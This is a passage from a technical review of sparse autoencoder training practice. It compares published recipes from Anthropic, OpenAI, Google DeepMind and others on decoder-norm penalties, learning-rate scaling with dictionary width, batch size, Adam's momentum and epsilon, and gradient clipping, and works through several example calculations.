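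In an earlier online comment, Rajamanoharan described the norm-weighted version as slightly worse than the original on this trade-off, though possibly worth using because it simplifies training. This held when both versions also followed Anthropic's recommendations to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and increase λ gradually. The result suggests that the norm-weighted penalty does little to lower the loss when combined with the other improvements, at least for Gated SAEs. However, only the version with the plain penalty used resampling, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

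A Gated SAE has an extra loss term that trains the gate by reconstructing x through a frozen copy of the decoder. According to the same comment, freezing the decoder in this term but not in the penalty gives worse results than treating it the same way in both. The column gradient above suggests why. The penalty pushes each column to shrink, and the reconstruction term normally opposes this. Freezing the decoder in the extra term removes that term's contribution to the opposition, while the penalty still shrinks the columns.

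Results on dead latents also vary too much for the penalty to be the whole explanation. Brzozowski and Chung use the norm-weighted penalty throughout, and their standard ReLU SAEs had about 20% dead latents at a width of only 4,096. They trained on 50 million tokens, far fewer than Anthropic, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times Anthropic's. When they kept the penalty but forced a·w to equal 1 for every latent, the share of dead latents fell almost to zero. The relation between a latent's encoder row and decoder column may matter more for preventing dead latents than the rule about column length.

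Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used both rules in one study. Their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small had unit-length columns and used resampling. For the GPT-4 baselines, they switched to the norm-weighted penalty and replaced resampling with a gradual increase in λ over the first 5% of training. The GPT-4 baselines also had few dead latents, which supports using the weighted penalty and gradual increase together in place of resampling. But the language model changed along with the recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either.

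### Use in later designs

The norm-weighted penalty has become a common default for ReLU SAEs despite this gap in the evidence. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists 252 SAEs from the SAEBench suite, 36 for each of seven architectures, and identifies the standard ReLU design as Anthropic's April 2024 version. Comparisons that use those 36 ReLU SAEs as the baseline therefore measure newer designs against the norm-weighted recipe, not the 2023 one.

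Whether a later SAE design needs unconstrained decoder column norms depends on how it enforces sparsity. In June 2024, Anthropic compared Gated and TopK SAEs with its standard SAEs, and left the norms unconstrained for the Gated SAEs but not for the TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the decoder-norm weighting does not apply to them.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a JumpReLU recipe with a different sparsity penalty:

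λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖w_i‖)

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, so every clearly active latent adds about the same amount to the penalty, however strongly it fires. In the toy SAE, latent 3 has f‖w‖ = 1.9, and tanh(4 × 1.9) is almost exactly 1.

Although tanh levels off, the autoencoder could still lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns if the formula left out the column length ‖w_i‖. Dividing the activation by 10 would reduce the tanh to tanh(0.76) = 0.64, and dividing it by 100 would reduce it to 0.08. The factor ‖w_i‖ prevents this, as it does in the L1 penalty.

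Folding a JumpReLU SAE also requires multiplying each latent's threshold by the same factor as its encoder row. Anthropic's formulas rescale only the encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column. If latent 3 had a decoder column of length 0.1 and a threshold of 5, its raw value of 19 would pass before folding. Folding reduces that value to 1.9, which would fail the old threshold but passes the rescaled one of 0.5.

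### Ranking latents by contribution in Llama Scope

A TopK SAE can also use decoder column lengths when ranking its latents. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does this for 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. These SAEs rank the latents by f_i‖w_i‖, keep the top k and pass the unweighted activations f_i of those latents to the decoder.

Suppose one latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder column of length 0.5, while another has an activation of 1.5 and a decoder column of length 1. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 1 would keep the first, which adds a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction. Ranking by f_i‖w_i‖ would keep the second, which adds a vector of length 1.5.

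Ranking latents by f_i‖w_i‖ restores the equivalence for TopK, because moving scale between a latent's encoder and its decoder leaves this product unchanged and so can't affect which latents survive. Folding the decoder norms into the encoder after training gives an ordinary TopK SAE with unit-length decoder columns that keeps the same latents on every token. He et al. fold their trained SAEs, then replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold chosen so that k latents fire on average. One threshold can work for every latent because folding puts all the activations on the same scale.

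He and colleagues also wanted to avoid rescaling the columns and projecting the gradient. They conjecture that the projection adds noise to Adam's momentum and makes training less efficient. Anthropic's 2023 team found that adding the projection lowered the loss slightly. That finding is compatible with the conjecture because the team kept the columns at length 1 both with and without the projection, and so did not test whether free columns would do better still.

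Llama Scope uses a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for every SAE, but columns start at length 0.5 in the SAEs with 32,000 latents and 0.25 in those with 128,000. By the angle formula, columns in the wider SAEs initially turn twice as fast at the same learning rate. A learning rate from one SAE recipe therefore may not suit another that starts its columns at a different length, even if both use Adam with the same constants.

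## How the learning rate changes with dictionary width: OpenAI's scaling runs

A learning rate that suits a narrow SAE can be too high for a wide one. Before training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues swept learning rates on narrower SAEs and extrapolated the trend. They lacked the compute to train the full-size SAE to convergence even once, so they could not try several learning rates on it. They reported that the best learning rate fell in proportion to one over the square root of the dictionary width, and some training code now uses this rule by default.

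### What OpenAI measured

The published sweep covers six widths, doubling from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, and learning rates from about 10⁻⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻³. Gao and colleagues trained these SAEs until the loss had settled to within a small tolerance, then recorded the final squared error and the number of tokens this took. Training at higher rates usually took fewer tokens. In the slowest series, the count fell from 7.9 billion at the lowest rate to 2.0 billion at the highest.

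They summarise the result in one sentence: "the largest learning rate that converges scales with 1/√n". Their n is the number of latents, so in the notation used here

η_max ∝ 1/√m

The sentence gives an upper limit, the largest learning rate at which training converges. Elsewhere, the paper describes extrapolating the trend in the optimal rate, a different quantity. Both follow the same law if the optimal rate is the same fraction of the largest convergent rate at every width, which is plausible but is an extra assumption. Anyone applying the rule has some margin for error if they scale down the rate that gave the lowest loss at a small width, but none if they scale down the largest rate that converged.

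To use the rule, a researcher needs a good learning rate at one width. Suppose a sweep at 16,384 latents finds that 2 × 10⁻⁴ works well. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents is 64 times wider, and √64 = 8, so its rate should be 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 8 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares this with a rule discussed below, under which the rate is proportional to 1/m.

| Latents | Rate under 1/√m | Rate under 1/m |
|---|---|---|
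| 16,384 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 65,536 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,048,576 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16,777,216 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

At 16 million latents, the two rules differ by a factor of 32.

### How firmly the data fix the exponent

Gao and colleagues also fitted power laws for the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the error, separately for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the learning-rate sweeps were coarse.

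A coarse learning-rate sweep can distort the fitted exponent. For its ReLU baselines, OpenAI tried learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴, each double the one before. If a sweep with this spacing covered widths from 2,048 to 65,536, a 32-fold range, the best rate would fall by a factor of √32 ≈ 5.7 under the square-root rule, or 2.5 steps of the sweep. If the rate chosen at one end were one step too high or too low, the measured drop would be 1.5 or 3.5 steps, and the fitted exponent would be 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5.

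Averaging over several widths and values of k reduces this error, but extrapolation magnifies the remaining error. An SAE with 16 million latents is 256 times wider than the widest one in the published sweep. Over that increase in width, an exponent of 0.4 would divide the learning rate by 9, and an exponent of 0.6 would divide it by 28. The sweep is therefore good evidence that wider SAEs need lower learning rates, but weaker evidence that the rate should scale with the inverse square root of width.

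The fits also depend on one another, since the token budget depends on the learning rate, as Gao and colleagues note. The number of tokens to convergence grew with dictionary width m, roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-2 small exponent, a dictionary 64 times wider needs about 12 times as many tokens, while the rule divides the learning rate by 8. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which limits how far a weight can travel, therefore rises only about 1.5 times. Wide SAEs may need more data partly because they are trained with smaller steps.

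### Training to convergence and training on a budget

The best learning rate also depends on when training stops. Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs to convergence and others to the lowest error achievable with a fixed amount of compute. The best rate was about four times smaller for the SAEs trained to convergence.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the excess loss after T steps at a constant learning rate η is

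e^(−ηT) + η/10

in arbitrary units. The first term is what remains of the error the SAE started with, and it vanishes faster at a higher rate. The second is the noise that Adam's steps add for as long as the rate stays up. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best rate:

η = ln(10T) / T

The best rate is 0.46 with T = 10 and 0.11, about a quarter of that, with T = 60. A short run gains most from fast progress, while a long run has time to remove the initial error at a low rate and so gains more from reducing the noise. The constants are invented, but the best rate falls with training length in any model where higher rates bring faster progress and more noise.

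A fourfold difference in learning rate is as large as the change the square-root rule prescribes for a 16-fold increase in width. Copying a rate from a converged run into a short one could therefore do as much harm as using a rate meant for a dictionary whose width differs by a factor of 16. OpenAI's largest SAE falls between the two cases, because it trained on 40 billion tokens without converging. Gao and colleagues think an intermediate token budget is ideal in practice, but their two measurements give only a range for the best rate in such a run.

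### Anthropic's rates from compute budgets

Anthropic ties the learning rate to the compute budget instead of the width. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They first varied the number of latents and training steps at a fixed learning rate to find the best combination for each compute budget. They then swept the learning rate at several of these combinations. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in the budget, and they extrapolated this trend to their larger runs.

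This finding fits OpenAI's. For a given language model, compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, and so slightly faster than the square root of compute. Under the 1/√m rule, a budget 16 times larger would mean about four times as many latents and about half the learning rate. The longer training would lower the best rate further. Templeton and colleagues give no exponent in their account of the scaling laws, so their data cannot confirm that the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of width.

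For the final SAEs, the team swept a narrow range of learning rates around the value predicted by the extrapolated trend and kept the one with the lowest loss. This protects against a wrong exponent, provided the range is wide enough and there is enough compute for several runs.

The learning rate with the lowest loss among those tried can still leave most of a dictionary unused. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. These figures don't show that the learning rate caused the dead latents, because width, training length and the number of tokens per latent also changed.

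The order of the steps adds another uncertainty. If the best learning rate falls with compute, no single rate can suit both the smallest and the largest runs in the first stage. Some runs then perform worse than they could, which can distort the estimate of how many latents to use for a given compute budget. When Anthropic reported an earlier version of the analysis on a four-layer model in April 2024, it said that tuning the learning rate together with width and training length might change the trends.

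### The argument for 1/m

*Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a blog post, argues for a steeper rule, in which the learning rate is proportional to 1/m. The post draws on the maximal update parameterisation, a method for choosing starting weights and learning rates so that a training step changes a network's output by about the same amount at every width. Researchers can then tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.

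The reconstruction is a sum over latents. Adam moves each entry of a decoder column by about the learning rate η per step, in whichever direction reduces the error, so the changes from different columns tend to add up. If every latent contributes, doubling the number of latents m doubles the change in the reconstruction, and halving η brings it back to its original size.

However, most latents in a trained SAE contribute nothing to a given token. In a TopK SAE exactly k of them do, so one step changes each entry of the reconstruction by at most about

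η × k × (average activation of the active latents)

This expression does not depend on the width m. With k = 32, an average activation of 0.5 and η = 10⁻⁴, the change is 0.0016 whether the SAE has 16,384 latents or a million. The decoder argument is therefore not a reason to lower the learning rate as width increases if k is fixed.

The argument is stronger at the start of training a ReLU SAE. In Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the encoder rows start in random directions with zero biases, so about half the latents fire on any token, and the number that fire grows with m. Anthropic noticed that the reconstruction loss at initialisation increased with m and thought that this might cause problems for very wide SAEs. But the number of active latents soon falls, and a low learning rate for the whole run is an inefficient way to deal with its first few hundred steps.

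The post's own rules also correct twice for the same effect. When the width grows by some factor, they divide both the learning rate and the SAE's output by that factor. Suppose that every latent is active and the width doubles. Twice as many latents then contribute to each step's change in the reconstruction, which would double the change. Halving the learning rate cancels this, but halving the output as well makes the change half as large as before, when the aim was to keep it constant.

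The encoder rule is also doubtful. Adam scales each gradient entry separately, so adding rows to the encoder does not by itself make the existing rows move further. The post's argument for the rule is that a wider encoder has a larger gradient because the gradient has more entries, but the post includes no experiment that could settle the matter. OpenAI's sweep is the better guide, although its results are noisy.

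### Why a square root might be right

If the maximal-update argument fails when k is fixed, something else has to explain why wider SAEs need lower rates. One candidate is how rarely each latent fires. With a batch of B tokens and k active latents per token, the average latent fires on

q = Bk / m

tokens per batch. With k = 32 and OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens, q is 256 for an SAE with 16,384 latents, 4 for one with a million and 0.25 for one with 16 million.

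A latent's gradient is a sum over the tokens on which it fires, and a sum over fewer tokens is noisier. Relative to the useful part of the gradient, the noise grows as 1/√q. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, which is mostly noise late in training. Each step therefore consists of a random kick of size about η and a pull towards the best value of about cη√q·e, where e is the weight's distance from that value and c is a constant. The random kicks add about η² to the average of e² at each step, and the pull removes about 2cη√q·e². The two balance when

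e² = η / (2c√q)

To keep this leftover error the same at every width, η has to be proportional to √q, and therefore to √(Bk/m). When the batch size and k are fixed, this is the 1/√m rule.

The derivation treats all latents as equally common, but in practice some fire thousands of times as often as others. A single learning rate will then be too low for the common latents or too high for the rare ones. The approximation also becomes unreliable when q is below 1, because the average latent then receives no gradient in most batches. The derivation is a plausible but unproven explanation of OpenAI's result. It implies that the best learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size, which can be tested.

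The same reasoning suggests how to apply the rule to unusual architectures such as Switch SAEs, which are made up of smaller SAEs called experts. Mudide and colleagues set the learning rate of their Switch SAEs by the square-root rule, using the total number of latents across all experts. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, this gives a rate 2.8 times lower than for a single TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, although each expert is no wider. The lower rate makes sense if the right learning rate depends on how often latents fire, because each expert receives only about an eighth of the tokens.

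### Batch size as a confounder

Gao and colleagues used a batch size of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments, because large batches let them spread the work over many processors. They observed that earlier work tended to use 2,048 or 4,096. Batch size had little effect on their loss at convergence, as long as they chose the other optimisation settings appropriately, but it mattered substantially for runs on a fixed compute budget.

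If the best learning rate rises with √B, a 64-fold change in batch size changes it as much as a 64-fold change in width, so a rate quoted with a width but no batch size is incomplete. For example, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ that works with batches of 131,072 would become 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 2,048.

Anthropic's default learning rates seem to scale with the square root of the batch size. In April 2024, Anthropic gave 5 × 10⁻⁵ as a reasonable rate for batches of 2,048 or 4,096, and in January 2025 it gave 2 × 10⁻⁴ for batches of 32,768. The rate rose fourfold while the batch size grew by a factor of 8 or 16. Square-root scaling would raise the rate by a factor of 2.8 or 4, and proportional scaling would raise it by a factor of 8 or 16.

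The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic also changed the activation function, the penalty and the starting weights, and says that it did not extensively ablate these decisions. The starting weights alone make the two learning rates hard to compare. The new recipe draws each entry of a decoder column at random between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives a column length of about 0.58 instead of 0.1. Adam turns longer columns more slowly, so the new columns initially turn about 30% more slowly than the old ones, even though the learning rate is four times as high. The encoder rows became shorter instead. In an SAE with 32 times as many latents as dimensions, they start at a length of about 0.018 and initially turn about 22 times as fast as before.

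Batch size also affects what counts as a long run. At OpenAI's usual batch size, the 7.9 billion tokens of the slowest series amount to about 60,000 steps. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which is a sixteenth of the tokens but about 244,000 steps, four times as many. Such a run is short if data limits it but long if steps do, so it is unclear which of OpenAI's two best rates applies.

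### Constant rates, decay and warmup

OpenAI measured its width rule with a constant learning rate, while most later recipes lower the rate at the end of training.

| Recipe | Batch size | Learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 131,072 | From sweeps | Constant |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ by default | Linear decay to zero over the last 20% |
| Mudide and colleagues | 8,192 | From the 1/√m rule | Linear decay over the last 20% |
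| Anthropic, January 2025 | 32,768 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ by default | Linear decay to zero over the last 20% |
| Naihin and Stambler | 2,048 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 65,536 latents | 1,000-step warmup, then linear decay over the last 20% |

Decaying the learning rate helps because the leftover error above is proportional to η. A high rate early in training gives fast progress, and lowering it at the end removes most of the noise. The drawback is small, since a linear decay to zero over the last 20% of a run reduces the sum of the learning rates over all steps by only 10%.

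There is little direct evidence that learning-rate decay helps SAEs. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found that they did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed for convergence. Anthropic saw no gain from decay in 2023 and adopted it in 2024 along with many other changes, so its results do not isolate the effect of decay.

Two features of OpenAI's setup may have hidden a benefit from learning-rate decay. First, they tested decay when training to convergence, where the best learning rate is already four times lower and leaves less noise to remove. Second, they evaluated a running average of the SAE's weights with a coefficient of 0.999, which covers roughly the last thousand steps and smooths out much of the same noise that decay would. This averaging let them use slightly higher learning rates. They also noticed, anecdotally, that the number of dead latents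 fell when they decayed the learning rate of an SAE being trained on a fixed compute budget.

If the learning rate decays to zero in every run, the peak rate no longer directly sets the leftover noise, and the best peak rate might fall more slowly with width than 1/√m. Mudide and colleagues combined the square-root rule with decay, but they used the rule to choose their rates, so they did not test whether it holds.

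Learning-rate warmup affects a much smaller part of training, such as 1,000 steps, or 0.4% of the run, for Naihin and Stambler. Warmup limits the damage from Adam's first steps, when each weight moves by nearly the full learning rate based on a single batch. It also helps when a wide ReLU SAE starts with thousands of active latents, because it lowers the rate only while that problem lasts. OpenAI left warmup out by default to simplify its analysis, and its SAEs trained well without it. Nothing in the published recipes suggests that warmup lowers the final loss much.

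### One rate for every width, layer and site

Some projects do not scale the rate with width. Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses 7 × 10⁻⁵ for every width, whereas the square-root rule would change the rate by a factor of eight between 16,384 latents and a million. A single rate can work if it is low enough for the widest SAE, but the narrower ones then learn more slowly and must train for long enough to compensate. Gemma Scope does not refute the square-root rule, which OpenAI measured on TopK SAEs, because its different activation function, penalty and optimiser constants may also shift the best rate.

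Training libraries can adjust the learning rate for dictionary width without the user noticing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a library called sparsify, which trains SAEs at many places in a language model in a single run. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the default learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. The number of latents is the length of the activation vector multiplied by a fixed expansion factor.

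This makes the default learning rate differ between parts of the same model. In GPT-2 small, an attention module outputs 768 numbers per token, and the inner layer of an MLP has 3,072. With an expansion factor of 32, their SAEs have 24,576 and 98,304 latents, so the MLP SAE gets half the learning rate of the attention SAE. If the user sets a rate by hand, the library applies it to every SAE regardless of width.

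A rule based only on width gives the same rate to every layer whose activation vectors have the same length, and whether this is right is an open question. Gao and colleagues used only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Anthropic warned that its scaling trends were likely to vary with the language model and the layer.

SAEs reconstruct some layers' activations better than others. Mudide and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of one width at twelve places in GPT-2. The square-root rule prescribes the same learning rate for all of them. Variance explained ranged from 99.9% in the residual stream after an early layer to 78.2% at the MLP output of layer 8. The gap could be due to harder data, an unsuitable learning rate or both, and only a separate learning-rate sweep at each place would show which.

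Activation vectors can be much longer in some layers than in others, so OpenAI rescales each vector to length 1, much as Anthropic rescales whole datasets. Without rescaling, the decoder bias must change more during training in layers with long vectors, and in theory its learning rate should grow in proportion to their length. In OpenAI's experience, SAE quality varied little across a very wide range of learning rates for this bias.

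A learning rate tuned for one SAE design may work less well for another, which can also bias comparisons between them. To guard against this, Naihin and Stambler used several learning rates when they compared a standard encoder with one that scores latents largely by the angle between the encoder row and the input. The version with a single learned setting for all latents explained more variance at every rate they tried.

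## Adam's momentum, epsilon and gradient clipping: Gemma Scope and its contemporaries

The learning rate sets the size of Adam's steps only while gradients arrive regularly. Many SAE latents fire so rarely that they receive no gradient for hundreds of steps, and Adam's other constants then determine how far their weights move. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsities, all with an unusual β₁ of 0. Their other settings were ordinary, with β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and batches of 4,096 vectors.

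Setting β₁ to zero switches off Adam's momentum. The first running average then equals the current gradient, and each step becomes

θ ← θ − η · g / (√v̂ + ε)

Each weight still has its own step size, but it moves only when it receives a gradient.

### Where β₁ = 0 came from

The idea of training without momentum came from a list of training improvements that Anthropic published in February 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted it for their Gated SAEs and found a slight improvement. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team compared training with and without momentum at three places in a two-layer language model. Switching momentum off typically recovered more cross-entropy at a given L0. In the team's other experiments it sometimes made no difference, but it never made the results worse.

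When the team stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the encoder's input, the SAEs performed slightly worse with momentum on, but about as well as before with momentum off (β₁ = 0).

The progress update gives Adam's default β₁ as 0.99, which may be a slip, since the usual default is 0.9. If the team did use 0.99, their momentum averaged over roughly the last hundred gradients instead of the last ten, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether β₁ = 0 is better than 0.9.

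Anthropic withdrew its advice to set β₁ = 0 in March 2024. After fixing bugs and changing other parts of its training, it found that several of its earlier recommendations no longer brought a meaningful improvement. The recipe it published a month later used β₁ = 0.9. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also used 0.9 and found no major benefit from tuning β₁ or β₂. DeepMind's team knew of Anthropic's reversal but kept β₁ = 0, reasoning that it helped in some settings and did no harm in others.

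| Recipe | Batch size | β₁ | β₂ | Gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated SAEs | 4,096 | 0 | 0.999 | None listed |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0.9 | 0.999 | At norm 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 131,072 | 0.9 | 0.999 | On GPT-4 only |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 4,096 | 0 | 0.999 | None listed |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 32,768 | 0.9 | 0.999 | At norm 1 |

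Later projects have copied DeepMind's β₁ = 0, so the number of projects that use it is a poor measure of the evidence for it. For example, the medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) take this setting from DeepMind's JumpReLU work, along with β₂ = 0.999 and a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵.

### One gradient after a long silence

Rarely firing latents are the obvious place to look for an effect of momentum. Suppose a latent has been silent for so long that both of Adam's running averages have decayed to zero. It fires in one batch, which gives one of its weights a gradient g, and then falls silent again. After j further steps the averages are

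u = (1 − β₁) β₁ʲ g

v = (1 − β₂) β₂ʲ g²

Each step moves the weight by η · u/√v. The size of g cancels, and the steps form a geometric series with the sum

total movement = η · (1 − β₁) / (√(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁/√β₂))

With β₂ = 0.999, the weight moves in total 31.6 times the learning rate for β₁ = 0 and 31.8 times for β₁ = 0.9. Momentum barely changes this distance but spreads the movement over more steps.

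| Movement so far, in learning rates | β₁ = 0 | β₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| After 10 steps | 31.6 | 20.6 |
| After 20 steps | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| In total | 31.6 | 31.8 |

The calculation assumes a constant learning rate, a negligible ε and no rescaling of the decoder columns. It also assumes that training has run for several thousand steps, by which point Adam's correction for starting its averages at zero has little effect.

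At Gemma Scope's learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, a movement of 31.6 learning rates shifts each weight by 0.0022. This is a large change, about a tenth of the typical entry (0.021) in a unit-length decoder column with 2,304 entries, as in the residual stream of the smallest Gemma 2 model. If all the entries shift by this much, the column turns by about 6°. With β₁ = 0, this happens in a single step, possibly in response to a single token.

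However, few latents stay inactive that long. If a latent fires at regular intervals with the same gradient each time, Adam's average of squared gradients never decays completely, so each firing moves the weight less.

| The latent fires once every | Movement per firing, in learning rates | Average movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 batches | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 batches | 9.8 | 0.098 |
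| 1,000 batches | 25.1 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 batches | 31.6 | 0.003 |

Rare latents change more each time they fire but learn more slowly overall. These figures are for β₁ = 0. They are almost the same for β₁ = 0.9 if you add up all the steps that follow each firing.

The delay from momentum can do harm when a latent fires every few batches. If it fires every five batches and β₁ = 0.9, the weight has made only about 41% of the movement from the first gradient when the second arrives. The second gradient then partly repeats a correction already under way, and the weight can overshoot. With β₁ = 0, the first correction is complete before the second gradient arrives. The delay hardly matters for a latent that fires once in 100 batches, because the weight stops moving long before the next firing. For a latent that fires in every batch, momentum helps by averaging out noise. On this account, β₁ =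 0 should help only some latents, which fits the small and inconsistent gains that DeepMind reported.

Batch size may explain why OpenAI saw no benefit. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens is at the threshold for counting as dead. With batches of 4,096, it fires about once every 2,400 steps, and each firing moves its weights by about 30 times the learning rate. With OpenAI's batches of 131,072, it fires about once every 76 steps, and each firing moves them by about 9 times the learning rate, so OpenAI's live latents never reach the extreme case. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's batches in April 2024 were no larger than DeepMind's. The bug fixes may have mattered more.

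The size of the jump, measured in learning rates, depends mainly on β₂. The SAEs in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used β₂ = 0.95 with β₁ = 0.9, so their average of squared gradients covers only about 20 steps. The formula then gives a total of 5.8 learning rates, compared with 31.8 for Gemma Scope. The distance a weight moves is this total multiplied by the learning rate, which was much higher at 10⁻³. A weight of a long-silent latent would therefore move by 0.0058, more than twice as far as in Gemma Scope.

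### When ε limits the step

Adam's steps start to depend on the gradient's size once the gradients are small enough for ε to dominate the denominator. Gao and colleagues found that this can happen in SAE training.

The gradients are small because the training code averages them over the batch. If a latent fires on only one token in a batch of 131,072, averaging divides that token's gradient by 131,072. OpenAI therefore set ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, a sixteenth of the usual 10⁻⁸. For a weight whose gradient stays at 10⁻⁸, the usual ε halves the step, while OpenAI's reduces it by about 6%.

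Epsilon affects rare latents more than this example suggests. When a latent fires for the first time in a long while, √v is only 0.0316 times the size of the new gradient, so ε starts to matter at gradients about 32 times larger. The table shows the size of that first step as a fraction of an Adam step without ε. It covers a case where one token gives a weight a gradient of 0.004 before averaging and the latent fires on no other token in the batch.

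| Batch size | Averaged gradient | Step left with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step left with ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 76% | 98% |
| 131,072 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9% | 61% |

The starting gradient of 0.004 is invented, and real values depend on how the training code scales the activations and the loss. Dividing the squared error by the length of the activation vector, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for their Gated SAEs, makes the gradients even smaller. The comparison between the rows still holds in general. Lieberum and colleagues could leave ε at its usual value with batches of 4,096 and lose little, but the same value would almost stop the rarest latents from learning if the batches were 32 times larger.

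Gao and colleagues found that the exact value of ε hardly mattered once it was small enough, and they reduced it further for some of their largest runs as a precaution. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also uses ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, to train transcoders (networks like SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input) on image generators. Some of those transcoders used batches of only 1,024, and the usual ε would probably have worked at that size too, although a smaller one does little harm.

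### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping limits the damage from an occasional batch with a very large gradient. The training code computes a single norm for the gradient over all the SAE's weights. If that norm exceeds a threshold, the code scales the gradient down so that its norm equals the threshold.

Clipping matters because it shrinks outlier gradients relative to the rest. If it divided every batch's gradient by the same number, Adam would cancel almost all of the effect. Suppose a weight usually receives the same gradient at every step, and the norm of the whole gradient is usually 0.5. If one batch produces a gradient 100 times larger, with a norm of 50, clipping the norm at 1 reduces that gradient to twice the usual size.

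| | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Step on the outlier batch, β₁ = 0.9 | 3.3 learning rates | 1.1 learning rates |
| Step on the outlier batch, β₁ = 0 | 30 learning rates | 2.0 learning rates |
| Normal step 1,000 steps later | 0.46 learning rates | 1.0 learning rates |

The outlier gradient makes the weight jump off course and inflates Adam's average of squared gradients, which slows learning for a thousand steps or more. The jump is much larger without momentum, so clipping should matter more for recipes with β₁ = 0. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses β₁ = 0 and clips gradients at norm 1 to keep training stable.

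Clipping does not protect a latent that has been silent for a long time. Scaling its gradient down reduces u and √v by the same factor, so the weight still moves by 31.6 times the learning rate unless ε is large enough relative to √v to shrink the step. A lower learning rate or a lower β₂ would also make the step smaller.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their GPT-2 small SAEs without gradient clipping. On GPT-4, training became unstable and diverged at higher learning rates unless they clipped the gradients. Clipping substantially affected the loss they could reach with a fixed amount of compute, but not the loss at convergence. This makes sense because their best learning rate was about four times higher for the fixed-compute runs, which made clipping more important for stability. Runs to convergence can use a rate low enough to be stable without it.

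The effect of a gradient-clipping threshold of 1 depends on how the activations are scaled. Anthropic rescales its activation vectors to an average length of √d, where d is their dimension, whereas Gemma Scope's have a root-mean-square length of 1. With d = 2,304, and with the same SAE weights and relative errors, the gradients for the encoder and decoder matrices are about 2,304 times larger under Anthropic's scaling. A threshold that clips only rare outliers under Gemma Scope's scaling could therefore clip almost every batch under Anthropic's, so it is worth checking how often a copied threshold takes effect.

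Anthropic suggested in April 2024 that better starting weights might allow it to remove gradient clipping. Its January 2025 recipe changed the starting weights but still clipped at norm 1. Anthropic reported no run without clipping, so the idea remains untested.

Sometimes it is better to remove the source of the large gradients. The GDM Mech Interp Team's runs occasionally diverged when they used ghost grads, an earlier method of reviving dead latents. Ghost grads passes the raw values of supposedly dead latents through an exponential function. If one of those latents fired with a raw value of 10, the exponential turned it into about 22,000. The team capped the function at 1, and the runs stopped diverging.

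Gradient clipping doesn't help when a gradient is NaN (not a number), because the gradient norm is then NaN too. Gao and colleagues very occasionally got NaNs in the AuxK loss of their largest SAEs, and set that loss to zero whenever this happened.

### Averaging the weights

Clipping restrains the optimiser during training, while weight averaging cleans up the result. Gao and colleagues kept a second copy of the SAE's weights and updated it after every step:

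θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ

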